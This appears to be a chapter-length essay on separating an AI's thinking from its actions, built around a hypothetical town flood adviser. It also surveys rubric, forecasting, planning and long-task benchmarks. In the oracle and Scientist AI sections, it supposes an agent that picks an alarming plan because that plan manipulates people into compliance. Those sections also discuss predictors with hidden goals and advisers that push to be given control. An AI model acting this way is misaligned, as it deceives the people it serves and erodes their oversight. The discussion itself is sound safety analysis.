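Permission to act is also different from acting unprompted. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates self-directed behaviour from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as social behaviour and goal formation. Each dimension gets one score for when somebody is using the system and another for when it is idle. To score 4 when idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, which removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does something that comes from its own internal state. A nightly job fails because it only follows a schedule.

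ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 1.57 while in use, below Apple's Siri at 1.71, a surprising result for a test of thinking. Three agents for office and programming tasks averaged 2.3 to 2.4 in use but only 0.6 to 1.9 when idle. Only Airi, a companion program, passed the idle test, averaging 3.71 in use and 3.86 when idle. Presgraves developed Airi, did all the rating alone and scored the other systems mainly from documentation, so Airi's lead needs confirmation. What starts a process doesn't determine whether its result is an output, like an unprompted note on the duty officer's desk, or an action, like a road closure that follows a timetable.

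The EU AI Act does not distinguish outputs from actions. Its definition of an AI system covers both systems that advise and systems that operate equipment, and it refers to outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD's definition uses similar wording. A forecast influences the town when the council acts on it, and a barrier command influences it directly, so both count as outputs under these definitions. A test that used the term this way would not separate forecasts from commands.

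### One model in four deployments

Suppose the town connects one unchanged model in four ways. In each case, the model receives the same readings and predicts that Mill Lane will flood by seven o'clock.

| Deployment | What happens | User's role for Feng and colleagues | Level for Zheng and colleagues | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A clerk pastes in the readings. Staff plan and do everything else. | Operator | A2 | Outputs |
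| Planner | The system drafts a plan, revises it after the officer's comments, and sends each alert or barrier command only when she approves it. | Consultant | A3 | Outputs, if she really decides |
| Supervised operator | The system moves the barriers itself while the officer watches and can reverse it. Alerts still need her approval. | Approver | A3 | Barrier commands are actions, draft alerts are outputs |
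| Operator | The council sets a policy before winter. The system then sends alerts and closes roads, and staff have only a log and an off switch. | Observer | A5 | Actions |

The planner and the supervised operator are both at A3 because that level covers commands that wait for approval as well as reversible commands that don't. If the officer actually decides on each command, the system has only made a proposal. For granting permissions, though, it is safer to draw the line below A3, because the planner is already connected to the barriers and the officer may come to approve commands out of habit. Zheng and colleagues would allow the full operator only if the system were at C5, however good its forecasts.

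Now suppose a branch has jammed the upstream gauge, making the forecast wrong. A clerk who knows that gauge may catch the mistake in the adviser deployment, but in the operator deployment the people of Mill Lane are already outside in the rain. The forecast should get the same mark in all four cases because it is equally bad in each.

### Whether agency belongs to the model

If the same model can be an adviser or an operator, asking how much agency it has may be a mistake. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) draws on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to each other and to machines in particular situations, not a quantity inside a system. In attributing it, people also settle who has to answer for what happens. In one study the paper cites, some people came to see a chatbot as an agent and others did not. Timaite and Castelle also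 suspect a motive behind talk of "increasingly agentic" models, because it can move blame from the developer to the model.

*Lost in Definition*, a brief from the think tank CSIS, applies a similar view to the armed forces. It recommends asking where a system sits in the flow of decisions, what it can start without approval, and who is responsible when it acts. It warns that a military staff might install a "simple planning assistant" and later find that officers debate less and nobody knows who answers for a bad plan.

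This argument is convincing about actions. Whether an evacuation plan is an output depends on who receives it and whether she checks it, which can't be learned by inspecting the model. The argument is much less convincing about the quality of a forecast, because whether the river reaches five metres doesn't depend on whom the town holds responsible. So the town can accept that agency is a social relation and still measure what its adviser can work out. It should also record, beside each permission, the name of the person responsible for it.

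### Designs meant to think without acting

All four deployments control the system from outside. Some researchers would prefer a system that has no goals. An early idea was the oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, breaks an ordinary agent's work into steps. The agent observes, builds a model of the world, forecasts the effects of possible actions, chooses the one with the best consequences and carries it out. A planning oracle makes the choice differently. It looks for the plan that would work best if people followed it and ignores how likely they are to do so. In symbols,

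- an ordinary agent picks the plan π with the highest E[U | do(π)];
- a planning oracle picks the plan π with the highest E[U | do(π), people follow π].

U is the value of the outcome, do(π) means that the system outputs the plan π, and E is the expected value given the conditions after the bar. Suppose an honest plan would save 100 people and an alarming plan would save 80, but only if the town follows the plan it is given. The chance of that is 50% for the honest plan and 95% for the alarming one. The agent compares 50 with 76 and picks the alarming plan, while the oracle compares 100 with 80 and picks the honest one. The oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers, though its plan may turn out badly if they follow only half of it.

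Planning doesn't require goals of one's own. An agent needs goals, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act, but different people or machines can supply each of these. Management consultants plan for their clients' goals, and a locksmith can work out how to burgle a house without wanting to burgle it. A planning system could likewise take the goal as part of the question. Such a system may be hard to build. Training a strong general planner might produce goals by accident, its developers might add some on purpose, and the separate parts may not work together as well as a single agent.

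The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a more radical design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In their view, dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. They would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system's output to probabilities. One part proposes theories that explain the data, and another uses them to estimate how probable an answer is. The system treats a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and leaves open whether the sentence is true. It keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue anything over time.

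*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a training condition called consequence-invariance. Training may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after people see its predictions. Developers could train a flood predictor on past floods, for example, but could not reward it for getting people to leave. Separate code, which people can inspect, does any searching or acting. That code also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

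They prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their distance from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training contains no signal that favours them. The result covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not honest mistakes, misuse or any agent that people build around it.

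*AI and World Models* (2026) argued against the earlier proposal on the grounds that nobody can prove general results about a system made of neural networks without a workable theory of them, and none exists. The later proof answers part of this objection, but it assumes that C is small in place of the missing theory.

### A plan acts through the people who follow it

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that an oracle still affects the world, because its users act on its answers. Arbital adds that limiting a system to text doesn't make it safe. If the system chooses its words for their consequences, it is still an ordinary agent that acts through text.

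Even a system that aims only at accuracy can face a choice between outcomes. Suppose it forecasts that the shops will run out of sandbags, and people rush to buy them until the shops run out. If it had forecast that stocks would last, people would have stayed at home and the forecast would also have been correct. Accuracy therefore can't determine which forecast to give, and whatever does determine it also determines whether the shops run out.

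One way to avoid the circularity is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but the answer then describes a town that didn't get the warning. Bengio and colleagues instead have the predictor estimate the effect of publishing each forecast. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the separate code chooses between them under rules that people can audit. The forecast still influences the town, but the council can see how the choice was made and change the rules.

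*Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan makes good use of everything its owner has, including the AI itself. The flood adviser may therefore recommend that the town connect it to the barriers. That recommendation is still an output, and the council can refuse it, but a council that always adopts the best plan will end up with the AI operating the barriers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that asking even a Scientist AI for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, and proposes that a second copy of the AI assess whether releasing an answer would do harm.

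### Thinking involves choices too

To forecast well, a system has to make choices about its computation, such as whether to run the simulation again or which gauge to examine first. Arbital describes an AI that only estimates probabilities and can't choose its next thought for its usefulness. Such an AI might be safe but useless, "much like a rock". The essayist Gwern Branwen goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, where a system learns from rewards which choices work best.

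Bengio and colleagues accept that a system may need to choose its tools and searches, but they require that any part that learns to make these choices be judged only by whether predictions improve, never by an effect on the world. Such a part has a goal, but the goal concerns the calculation. If the adviser simulates the east bank before the west bank, only the forecast can change. The distinction weakens when a calculation needs something from outside, as when the adviser asks a clerk to drive through rising water to read a gauge. That request must also be classified as an output or an action. It is an output because the clerk can refuse, but she could die carrying it out.

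### Competition from systems that act

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues on economic grounds that AIs that only compute and advise will lose out to AIs that act and learn from the results, because the advisers will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that companies build agents because their customers want them. CSIS cites evidence of this demand from a survey of organizations in 116 countries, in which 35% of respondents had begun to use agentic AI.

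One reply is that advisers and agents can specialize instead of competing, because most of a system's intelligence comes from learning to predict large amounts of fixed data. Another, from Bengio and colleagues, is that separate code can run searches and query databases for their predictor without giving it goals. Neither reply shows that advisers will keep up with agents, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent with tools to later work. Advisers may still keep some jobs in fields like well equipment, where a mistake can be permanent and the freedom to act adds more risk than value.

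If the economic argument is right, it undermines the hope of making AI safe by building only advisers, but it is less of a problem for measurement. The town could still have an adviser and an operator forecast the same past floods, with both disconnected from the barriers, and compare the results. If learning from action improves thinking, the operator's forecasts should be better.

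## Scoring analyses, assessments and plans

To compare the flood adviser with another system, or with a hydrologist, the town has to grade what each produces. An expert can check an analysis on the day the system writes it, but the town cannot grade an assessment until the river has risen or stayed down. Plans are the hardest to grade, because the town will not evacuate a care home just to test one.

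### Exact answers and proofs

An analysis is easiest to grade when its question has one right answer. If the town asks how many houses lie below the five-metre line, a program can compare the reply with a surveyor's count. This takes little work, and any two graders will agree. But a correct number doesn't show how the system got it. The system may have guessed, remembered a published report or made two mistakes that cancelled out. Many useful questions also have no single right answer, such as why the east bank flooded first last winter.

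In mathematics, testers can grade the reasoning too. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and stated assumptions under fixed rules of logic, so a lucky guess or good prose isn't enough. But someone has to translate the claim into the checker's formal language, and the checker can't verify that the translation means what the person intended. If an engineer wants a proof that a barrier holds up to five metres and a colleague enters the limit as five feet, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Most analyses of a flood also depend on facts about soil and rain that logic alone can't establish.

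### Rubrics

For open questions, experts can write a rubric, a list of things an answer should or shouldn't contain, each worth a number of points. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large medical example. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation ends with a question for the model to answer. The doctors' rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, as TechRound reports, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets each one.

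A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score for one conversation is

score = (points of all the criteria the answer meets) / (sum of the positive points available).

If a checklist has criteria worth 8, 4 and −6, an answer that meets the first and the last scores (8 − 6) / 12, or about 17%. A bad enough answer scores below zero. The overall result is the average score over conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes that this gives each conversation equal weight, however long its checklist is.

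Scores depend heavily on the choice of questions and criteria. In older figures from OpenAI, the model o3 scored 59.8% on the full benchmark, 31.6% on a set of hard conversations and 92.8% on a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated.

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a harder version, HealthBench Professional. About a third of its examples come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. According to LLM Reference, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5 by July, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's results are not comparable because Anthropic scores the benchmark differently. The scores include a deduction for length,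 because a long answer could otherwise gain points just by mentioning more things.

These results show that the models meet more of the listed criteria than the doctors do, but not that they make fewer serious mistakes, because a rubric can only penalize mistakes it covers. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting a single medical error in an otherwise unchanged answer and scoring both versions. In one case, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose and got almost the same score as the original.

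They measured how often the rubric ranked the original answer higher, counting a tie as half, so a perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.5. HealthBench scored only 0.599, and HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, scored close to 0.5. Ties were the most common result on both. Clinicians examined a sample of the errors and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although clinicians strongly agreed that they mattered.

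Farrow and colleagues planted these errors, so the results don't show how often models make them on their own. Rubrics worked best when they named the exact fact that might be wrong. Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped, but the grader then flagged some real studies as invented. In a set of answers whose rubric scores had tied, checking every claim against a web search caught about three quarters of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those were false.

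### Comparing finished work

Professionals can also judge an analysis by comparing it with a colleague's instead of using a checklist. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this for work such as reports and presentations. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals compare an AI system's work with a human expert's on the same task. In 2025 the best models were approaching the experts in quality, and performance had been improving roughly linearly. More reasoning effort, more background information and a better harness all raised it further.

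A professional who reads the whole report can notice an error that nobody thought to list. But the result is relative. One evacuation plan wins even if both would fail, and a system's record improves if its human rivals are tired or careless. Judges may also prefer the report with the better charts. A town that used this method should hide which plan came from the machine and also ask the judges whether they would be willing to use each plan at all.

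### Probabilities and the Brier score

An assessment such as "80% likely to flood by evening" is neither right nor wrong by itself. The usual way to grade it is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if Mill Lane floods and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 every time. Testers average the scores over many events, because a single flood says little about the forecaster.

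The Brier score has the useful property that a forecaster does best on average by being honest. Suppose the adviser believes that the probability of a flood is q but announces p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. An adviser that believes the probability is 30% and says so expects a score of 0.21. If it says 90% to get people to act, it expects 0.57.

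But a low score doesn't always mean skill. If Mill Lane floods on two days in a hundred, a system that forecasts a 2% chance every day gets an excellent score of 0.0196 without using any data about the river. The town should compare the adviser with that simple rule on the same days. An average score also doesn't show whether events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, a property called calibration.

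The town's plan to use 200 past floods also has a problem, because a model's training data may include accounts of them. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that AI systems match the best human forecasters on questions whose answers are already known, because many reports of those experiments acknowledge that information leaked. The town can use unpublished records or, better, floods that haven't happened yet.

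### AI systems and superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses future events in this way. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute expected AI to match the superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company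 Cassi AI ranked first among them. It was also one of the first AI systems to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, where the superforecasters still had a clear lead in April.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024. The firm has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters answered different questions from the ones AI systems face now, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the current ones. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time limits and without teams, which probably held them back.

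Copying is a more basic problem in measuring thinking. Some models receive the current market price with the question and repeat it. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions, according to the benchmark's managers. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price they were given, although Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. A good score on market questions may therefore reflect the traders' thinking as much as the system's. To avoid this in the flood test, the town can withhold the national weather service's forecast, or give it to every forecaster and score only how much each one improves on it.

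### Plans checked against rules

A validator is a program that checks a plan step by step without carrying it out. It needs a description of the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions and results of every permitted step. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem about stacking blocks, a hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. For each step, the validator checks the conditions and updates its record of where everything is. It rejects the plan if any condition fails or if the final arrangement doesn't meet the goal.

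Language models were bad at planning at first. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) translated models' plans from English into a formal language and checked them with a validator called VAL. Given one worked example, models solved 75 of 600 Blocksworld problems in one set of trials and 12 of 600 in another. Even GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld test cases in *PlanBench* (2022), a wider set of planning tests.

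Those results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) found that the strongest models had caught up with specialized planning programs. Its Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and the longest plan from LAMA, the conventional planner used for comparison, had 1,194 steps.

Passing a validator is strong evidence that a plan obeys the rules, but people have to write those rules and may leave some out. A validator for the flood plan could check that no bus crosses a closed bridge and that no shelter takes more people than it has beds. If the rules don't include the four minutes it takes to load a wheelchair, the validator will accept a timetable that allows only one. A mistake in translating the plan into formal language can also make a good plan fail or a bad one pass.

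### Plans tried in a simulation

Testers can use a simulation when the right next step depends on what the last one revealed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Microsoft built for medical diagnosis. The simulation turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to a diagnosis. A second AI model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a result only when asked for it.

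Ordering a test here is simulated. If a system ordered a biopsy in a hospital without needing anyone's approval, it would be acting on a patient. In the simulation, the gatekeeper returns a paragraph of text, and a separate cost estimator adds up the price of the tests. The exercise therefore measures how well the system chooses what to find out next, without putting a patient at risk.

Microsoft published new results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO has AI agents debate a case like a panel of doctors. It correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of complex journal cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians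 worked alone, though a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases as hard as the journal ones.

The simulation also has to supply results for tests that the published cases don't include. When the gatekeeper answered "not available", it revealed that the doctor was on the wrong track, so Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper invent plausible results instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses found only eight that might be a problem, so this probably didn't distort the scores much. Still, an invented result is only a model's guess about the patient. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital, which would test the system without a gatekeeper.

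### AI models as graders

Several of these tests use an AI model as the grader, because experts can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. These graders tend to be biased towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and text in a style like their own. They also overlook faults. Farrow and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI graders missed planted flaws more than half the time.

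To check a grader, testers have people grade a sample of the same answers. Simple agreement can mislead, because a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts nine times out of ten if nine answers in ten are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement observed − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If a grader and a hydrologist agree on 90% of plans and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. When Nori and colleagues compared their AI judge with physicians, κ was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. In most of the few disagreements, the judge was too strict.

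Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any grader can match them. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared a grader with physicians on HealthBench criteria, using a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. The grader scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. The grader was therefore about as reliable as another physician, though neither score is high. *MeditronFO* also found that switching graders changed scores by different amounts for different kinds of criteria, so results from different graders can't be ranked together.

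The town could have two hydrologists grade fifty plans separately before letting an AI model grade the rest. It should show the model each pair of plans in both orders, add irrelevant paragraphs to a few plans, and insert some dangerous mistakes. Even perfect agreement with the hydrologists on every criterion won't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric.

### One evacuation plan, graded

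Suppose the care home by the bridge has 60 residents, and the forecast puts the bridge under water at six o'clock. The town has two buses with room for 12 residents each, and a round trip to the school on the hill takes 40 minutes. One system writes a polished plan in which the buses first leave at five and "continue until every resident is safe". Another writes a clumsy plan, full of abbreviations, in which they start at 4:20. An AI model grades both against this rubric:

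| Criterion | Points | Polished plan | Clumsy plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the care home first | 10 | Met | Met |
| Gives every street at risk a route and a leaving time | 8 | Met | Met |
| Names a shelter with enough beds | 6 | Met | Met |
| Is easy for residents to follow | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Covers medicines and pets | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Sends someone along a road that will be under water | −10 | Not met | Not met |
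| **Score** | | **30/30 = 100%** | **24/30 = 80%** |

The polished plan scores higher, but it would leave 12 people behind. Its buses can take 24 residents at 5:00 and another 24 at 5:40, but by 6:20, when they are ready for a third trip, the bridge is under water. The clumsy plan fits in a third trip at 5:40 and gets everyone out. The polished plan should have lost points on the last criterion, but it never mentions a 6:20 departure, so the grader found no dangerous trip to penalize.

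The town could add a criterion worth −10 for any plan that can't move everyone in time with the buses available. The polished plan would then drop to 20/30 (67%), below the clumsy one. It would still pass if the pass mark were 60%, because its points for good routes and a paragraph about pets would partly offset the penalty for stranding 12 people. Some criteria should therefore be conditions that a plan must meet before anyone adds up its points. A validator with the bus timetable can check whether the plan moves everyone in time, but a hydrologist or transport officer should still read it for problems the rules don't cover.

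## Testing thinking separately from carrying out

Suppose the town asks its flood adviser for a timetable of 300 bus trips, and trip 140 takes passengers to a shelter that is already full. The town can't use the timetable, and it can't tell from this error why the adviser failed. The adviser may have had no sound method for matching passengers to beds, or it may have had one but lost count after a hundred trips. It may have needed a spreadsheet it didn't have, or put little effort into a task it could have done.

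Testers can tell these causes apart by changing one condition at a time. They can supply the method, ask for the answer in another form, add a tool or describe the task differently. If only one of these changes fixes the timetable, the town knows the likely cause.

### Supplying the plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that the models could fail only at execution, meaning carrying out the plan's steps correctly.

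The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the tester names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and returns the new total. If "river" stands for 40 and "banks" for −15, the correct replies are 40 and then 25. The tester supplies both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model has nothing to decide.

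All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word, but they soon made mistakes. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this experiment, got every total right through turn 15 less than half the time. Someone who saw only the later totals might have concluded that the model couldn't look up a number and add it.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. A model that gets each step right with probability p gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. To find the length at which this falls to a chosen level s, set p^t = s and take logarithms:

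t · ln p = ln s, so t = ln s / ln p.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p. That is about 7 steps when p is 0.9, 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look tiny on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

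The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never repairs an error. In the experiments, p fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. The largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was completely correct, but models made more new mistakes as the share of wrong totals rose, even though a step counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer did not.

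Written reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. When models had to add up a list of words in one reply, even very large models that answered directly could handle no more than six words at 80% accuracy. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Researchers who report such results should therefore state how much reasoning the model was allowed to write.

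The test has weaknesses. A model can add numbers in groups and in any order, so 2,176 additions don't necessarily require 2,176 dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues also warn that success on the test is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, which offer many possible actions and often more than one good plan.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, a paper from Apple started a public dispute over whether failures on long tasks are failures of reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles:

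- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces at opposite ends of a line change places by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a piece of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
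- Blocks World is the block-stacking puzzle that planning researchers also call Blocksworld.

Testers can make these puzzles bigger without changing the rules. To move n disks in Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones onto it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255, and ten need 1,023.

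A program checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each size. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although most of their allowance was unused.

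Shojaee and colleagues then supplied the plan, as Sinha and colleagues later did. Shojaee's instructions included a complete solution method for Tower of Hanoi, so the model only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

A steep drop doesn't by itself show that reasoning has broken down. The ten-disk puzzle takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right will finish it only about 36% of the time (0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36). At 99% it would finish about once in 29,000 attempts.

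But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results very well either. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 100, which suggests about 99% accuracy per move. At that rate it would have solved the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but it solved that puzzle almost every time. With twelve disks it failed before move 50, so the size of the puzzle affected even the early moves.

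### Output limits, impossible items and programs

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen wrote it with the AI model Claude Opus and made three main objections.

One problem was length. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten of them, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a full solution with about twelve disks. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. The checking program counted this as a failure, just like an illegal move.

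Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat for three people, there is no solution for six or more pairs, so a model that correctly said so would have scored zero.

Lawsen supported the third objection with a small experiment, asking several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledged having run too few trials for firm statistics.

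Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke and full of errors, according to The Decoder. That is a good reason not to rely on its figures, but other researchers could check its objections, and Apple changed its paper in response to two of them.

The revised version leaves out Tower of Hanoi with more than twelve disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues still defend their main result. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any length limit. In River Crossing, models failed with three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves. Giving models the method for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, didn't help either.

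Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. When they turned off the randomness for DeepSeek-R1, the model collapsed at eight disks. With randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine, so randomness had helped slightly.

The program test shows that a model can state a correct method, but not that the model worked it out. Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues think that solutions to their puzzles probably appear in the models' training data. A tester who uses this format should choose a puzzle with unfamiliar rules. For the bus timetable, the town could ask the adviser for a procedure that assigns passengers to shelters, run it on an ordinary computer and see whether every passenger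 gets a bed.

### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers in Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and struggled from four disks on. They often made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

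The River Crossing tests used only solvable puzzles, and the result was completely different. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty, a problem discussed in "Measuring reasoning depth".

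Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, went back to supplying the plan. They gave models a rule for ten-disk Tower of Hanoi that requires almost no thought. When the number of the move is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, determines which disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences.

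Their explanation is that a model's internal calculations are all slightly off. The small deviations add up, and a wrong token appears only when the total passes a threshold. The accuracy over c steps is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r measures the noise, q is roughly the number of directions in which an answer can go wrong, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and the incomplete gamma function. For q = 2 this simplifies to

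a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at 100 steps would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Raju and Netrapalli's curve stays high for longer and then falls faster, which looks much more like the collapse in Apple's results.

The curve fitted most of the eight tasks, which were tested with about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The curve fitted again when the model had to follow one fixed method. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many patterns of decline, so the fit is only suggestive evidence about the cause.

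These experiments show that models can fail at Tower of Hanoi even when given the method. Shojaee and colleagues count following a procedure exactly as part of reasoning, so they call this a reasoning failure. Sinha and colleagues call it an execution failure because the models follow the correct plan for many steps before making a mistake. Much of this disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Testers can avoid it by separately reporting how often a system finds a correct method and how far it gets when given one.

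River Crossing gave Apple better evidence that models had failed to think the problem through, though only for the models it tested. A model that goes wrong at the fourth of 11 moves has probably not found a plan, since it has made too few moves for small errors to add up.

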